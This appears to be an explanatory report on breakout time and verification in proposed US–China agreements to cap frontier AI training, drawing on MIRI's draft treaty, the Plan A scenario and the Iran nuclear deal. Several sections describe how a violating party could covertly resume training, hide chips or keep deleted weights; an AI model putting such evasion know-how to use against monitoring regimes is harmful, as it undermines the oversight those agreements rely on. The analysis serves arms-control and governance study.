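# Breakout Time and Verification in Agreements to Limit Frontier AI Training

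## What an agreement on frontier AI training would limit

In agreements to limit artificial intelligence, breakout time is the time between a party's decision to break a limit and its reaching a stated result that the limit was meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control. It matters for AI because several groups now propose that states cap or pause frontier training, which is training meant to produce models at least as capable as the best in existence. If the United States and China signed such a cap and one of them later dropped it, openly or in secret, the other would want to know how many weeks, months or years it had. The answer depends first on what the agreement limits, and understanding those limits requires some knowledge of how companies make these models.

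### Training, weights and chips

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run starts from weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them repeatedly until the output improves. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

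A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. During a run, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages, so that they don't lose all their progress in a crash. A party that halts a run because of an agreement can keep its last checkpoint and resume training from it years later.

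Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Hardware is measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, with other chips converted into H100-equivalents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rate one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. For training, they assume the faster 8-bit format with the chips running at half their peak speed, which gives about the same figure. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP (a one with 25 zeros) would take twenty years on 16 H100s and under two weeks on 10,000. About 30 models had been trained with more than that many operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same work.

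Companies train frontier models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip handles only part of the job and must constantly exchange results with the others, so the chips usually sit close together on very fast links. A large training site is expensive, conspicuous and full of specialised equipment from a handful of suppliers, so most proposals for limiting AI focus on these sites.

### Kinds of limit

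The easiest limit to write down is a ceiling on the number of operations (FLOP) that any one training run may use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it, so they use operations as a proxy. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent from arms control, as it capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. On that trend, two years after signature, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model that would have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the parties signed. To keep limiting capability, a FLOP cap therefore needs either a falling threshold or restrictions on research, and Scher and colleagues propose both.

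A cap on chips limits how much hardware a party has rather than how the party uses it. A party with few chips cannot do a large training run quickly, whatever its intentions. However, the same chips also run existing models, so a tight cap restricts permitted uses as well as prohibited ones. A cap differs from a duty to register chips, which lets a party own as many as it likes provided that others can monitor them.

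Parties could also cap capability by prohibiting models that can do a specified task or that exceed a set test score. This kind of limit comes closest to addressing what people are worried about, and it does not become looser as algorithms improve. But developers find out what a model can do by testing it, after much of the training compute has been used. Inspectors would have to test checkpoints during the training run and trust the results.

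A full pause bans all new training but lets existing models keep running. This is the simplest limit to inspect, because inspectors only have to determine whether a chip is doing training or inference. Reinforcement learning makes that distinction somewhat less clear, because the model must generate attempts, which is inference, before the software can adjust its weights.

### MIRI's draft agreement

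The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The agreement would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until such a system could be made safe, potentially decades later. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would work under the council. Other countries would join later.

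Its core is a set of FLOP thresholds. The last column applies the authors' assumptions about chip speed to a cluster of 16 H100s.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only | 7.3 days to 2 years |
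| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

The main prohibition sets a ceiling below the amount of compute developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their ceiling by mid-2025. They set it below current training runs as a buffer against better algorithms, and describe the numbers as best guesses that would need more study.

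The agreement would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must gather its clusters into such facilities and file a register listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private owners keep their hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

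Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the registration threshold partly because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes cheating on unregistered chips impractical. The threshold is much less effective at enforcing the post-training limit. The weights of many large models are already public, and someone with a cluster just small enough to escape registration could post-train one of them past 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. This would violate the agreement because the run would have needed approval long before that point, but the shortage of chips would not prevent it.

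A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that time, as MIRI explains, the other parties may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This only works if the state announces its departure. For states that do not, the draft provides for short-notice inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action against the facilities concerned.

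### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which both countries first declare their compute and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably with checks that data centres run only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but the weights stay closed.

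Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the hardware limits most clearly. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. They also trace existing chips, all but a small remainder by the planners' estimate, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. From the early 2030s, companies train under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops at about the level of the most brilliant humans, while AI systems of that level work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

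Plan A moves through a full pause, a rising capability limit and a freeze, while MIRI's draft sets a low FLOP ceiling and intends to keep it there. This difference reflects a disagreement about how long a treaty can last. Plan A notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after thirty years, and argues that even a well-run full pause, which it calls Plan S, would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. It therefore favors using the time while the deal holds. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can be confident of solving alignment quickly, and they distrust plans that rely on early, possibly misaligned AI systems to do the research. Plan A concedes that anyone who thinks the deal is stable and that early scaling would help safety little should prefer Plan S.

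The two designs would also leave a violator with different equipment. Plan A has the parties build many more data centres during the agreement, and Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, accepts that these would speed up AI research if the deal broke down and the data centres survived. The scenario therefore places each country's new sites where its rival could seize them, so that the owner would destroy the chips first. MIRI's draft instead lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production, expressly to prevent a rapid breakout. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed that Plan A also rely mainly on limiting compute, with heavy restrictions on chip supply, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

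Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about caps on training. At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips, according to attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

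Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments. The visit did not produce a slowdown, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

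The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", and that Bessent insisted America must stay ahead.

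China's public reaction to calls for an AI slowdown has been hostile. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that argued for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry answered with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Beijing was rejecting a slowdown combined with containment, and its response to an offer on equal terms is harder to predict. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. So far they do not bind them much, since the White House accord with six leading firms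 contains nothing that legally compels the signers to change their behaviour, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. China's current rules also do not give an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

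David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept an AI commitment, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His claim about verification is fair as of December 2026. No foreign inspectors work in either country's data centres, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that robust checks on what chips are doing probably require physical access to them with current technology. The claim is much weaker if it means that verification is impossible, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from very few factories. An inspection regime could also be imperfect, as long as it found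 a violation while there was still time to respond.

No treaty limits AI training, so no state has broken out of one. The evidence on how long a breakout would take comes from models of hypothetical violations, analogies with nuclear arms control such as the 2015 Iran deal, and the conduct of AI companies that have slowed their own training.

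## What breakout time means, from uranium to AI

The best-documented breakout estimate concerns the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal that Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. American negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least one year from breakout, and both supporters and critics judged the deal largely by that figure. It covered only part of the work needed to build a bomb, although commentators often took it for the total time.

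### What the one-year figure measured

Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, or raise that share, by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power reactors typically use fuel below 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. In April 2015 the White House defined Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. That amount was 25 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*. The White House put the timeline at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

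At that point Iran would have had only gas. To make a weapon, it would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core and surround the core with precisely timed explosives. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies in 2015 expected these other steps to take about a year and assumed that Iran could do them while it was enriching. Because both estimates were about a year, confusing them did little harm. By March 2022 the time needed to produce the material had fallen to as little as one week, but American officials still put the remaining steps at about a year, so saying that Iran was a week from a bomb understated the time by a factor of about fifty.

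The one-year figure came from limits on the number and type of centrifuges, the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, and its enrichment level. The enrichment level matters because enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching 90 percent. Natural uranium has roughly 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 20 percent it has only four, so most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed.

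The deal limited Iran to 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, down from about 10,000. Surplus centrifuges went into storage, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, monitored them. The estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service and from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

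| Date | Time to enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Over 10,000 centrifuges running; about 200 kg of gas at 20 percent |
| Under the 2015 deal | About 12 months | 5,060 centrifuges; at most 300 kg at 3.67 percent |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Over 6,100 older centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones; 1,088 kg at up to 4.5 percent |
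| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | More advanced centrifuges and a more highly enriched stockpile |
| May 2025 | Probably under 1 week | Over 400 kg at up to 60 percent |

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later. Iran told inspectors about each step in advance and offered to reverse the steps in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association therefore warns against assuming that a country has decided to build a bomb because its estimated breakout time is falling. Breakout time measures what a country could do, and a government may shorten it just to gain leverage in negotiations.

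State Department officials judged that if Iran had returned to the original limits, its breakout time would have recovered only partly, staying below a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. Putting those machines back into storage would not have erased that experience. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* likewise warned that the longest achievable breakout time might soon be only months.

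An estimate of Iran's breakout time depends on knowing the starting point, which inspectors have been unable to confirm since the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. They cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has never let inspectors in. American and Iranian officials both say that enrichment has not resumed.

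### Covert breakout

The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities. *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (Acton, 2015) describes two other routes. Iran could have openly renounced its commitments, expelled the inspectors and built a bomb, and the main obstacle would have been the threat of American attack. Or it could have built a parallel programme at secret sites. Nuclear specialists call this second route sneakout, and it counts as covert breakout in this report.

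Past violations suggest that a secret breakout is the most likely kind. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton 2014) lists six states that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they were obliged to report, and none had tried to divert declared material that inspectors were watching. Inspections at declared sites probably explain much of this pattern, since a government that expects to be caught there will cheat somewhere else. A long breakout time at declared sites is still worth having, but it is a poor guide to how long a covert breakout would take.

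Critics of the Iran deal objected that Iran could delay inspectors at a suspect site for up to 24 days. Acton thought this would make no real difference, because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later. Iran tried to clean up a secret workshop in Tehran after it was exposed in 2002, and Syria did the same at a bombed reactor site in 2007, but the IAEA found nuclear material at both. A training run leaves no comparable residue on the chips, and an operator could delete the files in far less than 24 days.

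### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA has a method for deciding how quickly it must notice a diversion. It starts with the kind of material a state holds and estimates how long the state would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb, assuming that every other component is ready and that the workshops exist. It calls this the conversion time. Material that is closer to a bomb needs more frequent inspections. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these figures for states where the agency has not ruled out hidden nuclear activity:

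| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times. A state starting with metal could have the finished parts about three weeks before the agency's own deadline for detection. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought the conversion time realistic, since Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He found the one-month detection goal puzzling because it is longer than conversion takes but too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He thought it was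 too short even for IAEA staff to write a report and for the agency's board to pass it to the Security Council. The advisory group that proposed the goals in 1977 had described them as provisional guidelines, and tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

The same reasoning would apply to AI. A country with a stored checkpoint of a frontier model and data centres full of chips is like a state holding highly enriched uranium metal, and inspectors would need to watch it almost continuously. A country with a few hundred chips and only public models is closer to a state with reactor fuel.

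### What an AI definition has to specify

A breakout time for AI means little until someone specifies who is breaking out, from what starting point, whether openly or in secret, and toward what goal.

The party could be a state or a company. If it was leading when the limit took effect, it already has the best models, so any progress takes it past the frozen frontier, whereas a follower has to catch up first.

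The starting point includes the chips, weights, staff and methods that the party has on the day it decides to break out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, while the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve. Construction adds to a party's breakout time unless the party already has a data centre running permitted models, in which case the added time is almost zero.

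Secrecy slows a violator, who has to hide chips, power and people, but it delays everyone else's response too. If a state leaves openly, the others know at once, and a notice period gives them warning before the training starts. Finke recommends four months' notice, rather than the twelve in MIRI's draft, because signatories may need to leave quickly if a country outside the agreement starts building a frontier data centre. A longer notice period protects those who stay, but an outsider could overtake a departing state while it is still bound by the agreement.

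### One country, four end points

Suppose a country was six months behind the leader when both stopped training above MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The country has kept its staff and data centres, and it now secretly breaks the ceiling while the leader stays paused.

If the prohibited result is a single training run above the ceiling, the country needs about 28 hours of computing on 10,000 H100s, plus the time to prepare the data and software. The run would break the agreement, but the resulting model would be no more dangerous than many that already exist.

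Matching the leader's frozen models would take much longer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower with a six-month lag and estimates that it would need 12 months.

A decisive lead is harder to date because people mean different things by it. If a brief advantage would be enough, for example because the country could use its better models for a crippling cyberattack, it takes a little over 12 months. A decisive lead could also mean being first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, the follower never achieves this. Even if the leader waits out a full three-year pause, it overtakes the follower after restarting and builds such AI first, 39.6 months after the pause began.

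The follower has still not reached that level by then, which is itself below superintelligence. The follower's breakout time to superintelligence is therefore more than 39.6 months in this scenario, by an unknown amount.

| End point | Breakout time for the same country |
|---|---|
| A run above 10^24 FLOP | About 28 hours of computing, plus preparation |
| Matching the frozen frontier | 12 months |
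| A decisive lead | A little over 12 months, or never |
| Superintelligence | More than 39.6 months |

Gan's figures are inputs and outputs of an illustrative scenario, and they depend heavily on the follower's own research being weaker than the leader's. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

The Iran deal suggests how to choose among these end points. Negotiators measured the time needed to produce enough fissile material for a bomb rather than the time needed to finish the bomb, which made sense because a state can hide the later steps more easily. Breakout time should end at the last step that outsiders can expect to notice and prevent. For AI, that is probably the completion of a dangerous model's weights, since a file is much easier to hide than the data centre that produced it.

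### Gap, lag and catch-up time

In this example the country is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. Gan distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are at a given moment. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing.

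Catching up can take longer than the lag because a follower learns from the leader, for instance through published research or by training on the outputs of the leader's models. Suppose the follower is 60 capability points behind and both gain 10 points a month, so the lag is six months. Of the follower's 10 points, 2 come from its own research and 8 from learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows. It gains only 4 points a month from the leader when the gap is 30 points, and only 2 when the gap is 15. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

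Public estimates of the American lead measure how far behind China is. Finke puts the gap at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. If Chinese developers depend on American work as much as Gan assumes, catching up would take longer than these estimates suggest. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that the follower must initially borrow 81 percent of its progress for the two figures to be consistent. Nobody has measured that share directly.

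Breakout time equals catch-up time only for a follower trying to match the frontier. A leader that secretly resumes training starts at the frozen level, so the size of its lead does not affect how soon it passes that level.

### The timing test

To stop a violation in time, the other parties have to notice it, decide what to do and then do it:

detection delay + decision time + response time < breakout time

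Suppose that detection takes three months, the decision two and the response one, for a total of six months. The other parties would finish responding with six months to spare if the violator needs 12 months to reach the prohibited result, but two months too late if it needs only four. In the four-month case, even an instant decision would not be enough, because detection and response alone take four months. If the decision still took two months and the response one, inspectors would have to detect the violation in less than a month.

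Decision time is the easiest of the three to underestimate. Inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed enrichment sites in June 2025, and the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The referral took fifteen months even though governments had been watching the case closely for over twenty years. States willing to use force can move much faster, but an AI agreement that depends on a formal finding by an international body should allow for similar delays.

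Breakout time starts when a party decides to cheat, while detection delay starts with the violation. If the party first spends two months on preparations that break no rule, the others have two months less than the breakout time to detect the violation and respond. An agreement can recover some of that time by requiring parties to report such preparations, as MIRI's draft does with movements of chips.

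Breakout time can also change while everyone complies. In Gan's scenario, the parties' stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and a follower that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months to catch up, compared with 12 at the start. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

### Setting the permitted level by time

Most proposals choose a limit first and then ask how long a violator would need to get from there to something dangerous. A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, starts with the time. Taking the Iran deal as its model, it argues as follows:

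1. Today's models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it.
2. A model can therefore be harmless in itself and still be too close to the danger, because a violator could cover the remaining distance before anyone noticed.
3. The parties should set the permitted level so that a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. That means AI that improves itself without human help, or AI that enables attacks with biological weapons.
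4. Estimates of this time are unreliable and institutions are slow. If the parties aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one. If they aim for one year, they may have four months.
5. The parties can lengthen the breakout time by deleting the most capable models or by reducing the number of chips. They should do so again whenever a leaked method or an illegal release shortens it.

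The author thinks that, at the rate of progress in September 2026, AI was one to two years from fully improving itself. Freezing development at that point would not have met the target. The author therefore favours destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The strongest argument for the proposal is that AI progress speeds itself up. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms every human scientist takes 18 months at full speed, and the first half of the scale between them takes 15 of those months. Lowering the ceiling by a tenth of the scale therefore adds an average of three months to breakout time in the first half, but only about 18 days in the second. Parties that stop only when models are nearly dangerous would gain very little time.

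Uranium enrichment is also uneven, since going from 20 to 90 percent takes much less work than reaching 20 percent, but physicists can calculate the work for each step exactly. A permitted AI model can also help the team trying to surpass it by writing code and planning experiments, whereas a stockpile of enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster.

Reducing the number of chips would be more disruptive than reducing the number of centrifuges was. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the deal left it running roughly a quarter of them. A cut on that scale to AI chips would shut down three quarters of the capacity that serves ordinary users. Under the proposal, the parties could instead keep a weaker model and twice as many chips for about the same breakout time. Companies and governments that depend on AI services might well prefer that, but someone would have to know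 how much weaker the model must be to offset the extra chips.

Deleting weights is cheap compared with cutting chips, but very hard to verify. When Iran diluted or converted its 20 percent uranium under the interim deal, inspectors could measure what was left. A company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and a thief can copy a model while leaving the original in place. Even if every copy is deleted, a violator can still start from the best model whose weights are already public. The author estimates that such models are six to eight months behind the leading ones. He expects breakout from the frontier to take one to two years, so breakout from a public model would take 18 to 32 months, and the lower end still misses the target. The true figure could be lower because the engineers who built the deleted models would remember how they did it. Iran's experience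 with better centrifuges had the same effect on the one-year estimate. The proposal would therefore have to rely mainly on cutting chips, where the costs are highest.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a possible bomb. More than a decade of inspection reports showed how well Iran's older centrifuges worked, and the United States reportedly ran a set of the same machines to check its assumptions. Estimates of Iran's breakout time for June 2020 still ranged from three to six months, partly because the newer centrifuges had no such record. For AI, Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The proposal's safety margin covers a threefold error. A sixfold error would cut a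 three-year target to six months, and a response that takes three months for detection, two for the decision and one for action would then be too late.

This makes breakout time more useful as a target for negotiators than as a rule in a treaty. American officials used it that way with Iran. One of them described the concept to the Congressional Research Service as a framework for negotiating technical limits on enrichment. Those limits applied to the number of centrifuges, the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment, which inspectors could measure. An AI agreement could similarly translate a target of two or three years into a FLOP ceiling, a number of chips and a list of permitted models. Lowering those limits later would be harder. Each time researchers found a more efficient way to train, the parties would have to agree to give up models or chips they were already using, whereas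 Iran's main limits were meant to stay the same for ten or fifteen years.

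## What determines how fast prohibited training could resume

Breakout time depends on the chips, powered buildings, model weights, training methods and staff that a violator starts with, and on how much of the research existing AI models can do for it. A company that has kept all of these would probably need only a few months to train a better model than any yet built, while a country without chips would need years. Negotiators who want a breakout time of two or three years have to work out which chips and models a violator could have and still be that far from a prohibited result.

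### Computing time

The time that a training run spends on the chips comes from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100's top speed is 990 trillion operations a second, but real runs fall well short of it because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent of top speed, each chip does 396 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips together do about 6.3 × 10^15, so they need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips finishes the same run in about seven hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

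| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which makes each chip 2.5 times as fast. A violator with good engineers might achieve this speedup, which would divide every time in the table by 2.5.

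The available figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 fit the formula reasonably well. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) suggest that the company trained it for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100 chips, which are roughly a third as fast as H100s. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If these figures are right, the chips achieved about 30 percent of their top speed.

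Frontier runs have become longer since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that training time across 38 leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. This reasoning is weaker during a pause. If chips and methods stop improving, the only drawback for a violator who trains for eighteen months on a small cluster is that inspectors have longer to find it.

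### What the formula leaves out

The final run is a small part of the work behind a frontier model. Before it starts, developers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate training data and abandon runs that go wrong. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These budgets mostly pay for time on chips, so a final run that fills a cluster for one month implies between four and ten months of total work on the same cluster.

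A violator would probably need less than that. The budgets also paid for basic research and for models that the companies never released, and someone repeating a known recipe can skip many of the experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

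More chips do not speed up all of the preparation. Developers increase the size of their runs in steps, and they need the results of one step before they can plan the next. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than expected. A violator that jumped from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would risk wasting its month of computing on a failed run.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and links, run at 15 to 35 percent of top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. If a whole run of 10^26 FLOP went at 10 percent, 100,000 H100s would take almost four months to finish it rather than one. Developers also have to prepare the tasks and graders and test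 the result. A violator could skip most of the safety testing to save time, but it would still need to check that the model worked.

The chips are usually used for other work as well. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. Much of the company's capacity was serving users at the time. A company that secretly diverted that many chips would have to slow or ration its service, and customers would probably notice.

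### Chips and powered data centres

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, based on Berg and Ho's power figures. Elon Musk's company xAI holds the record for building at this scale, having built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Berg and Ho write that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report that the site later held roughly 200,000 H100s and similar chips, plus about 30,000 newer ones, and drew around 300 megawatts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI's second site in Memphis reached 200 megawatts in six months, while large clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months.

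Larger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest American projects, estimates that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The shortest figure was xAI's own projection for its second site. But a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in four days. A violator that wants to train one model with that much compute needs a much smaller site, so construction times of 4 to 16 months are the better guide.

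An agreement that stops construction halfway could leave a violator with much less to do. Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images and permits, and by default it assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. A country that already had finished shells, a power supply and chips would therefore be about five months from running the chips.

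Chips are much harder to replace than buildings because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a secret factory could not currently produce frontier AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their draft agreement leaves the chips running under inspection, and they acknowledge the concern that this makes breakout too fast.

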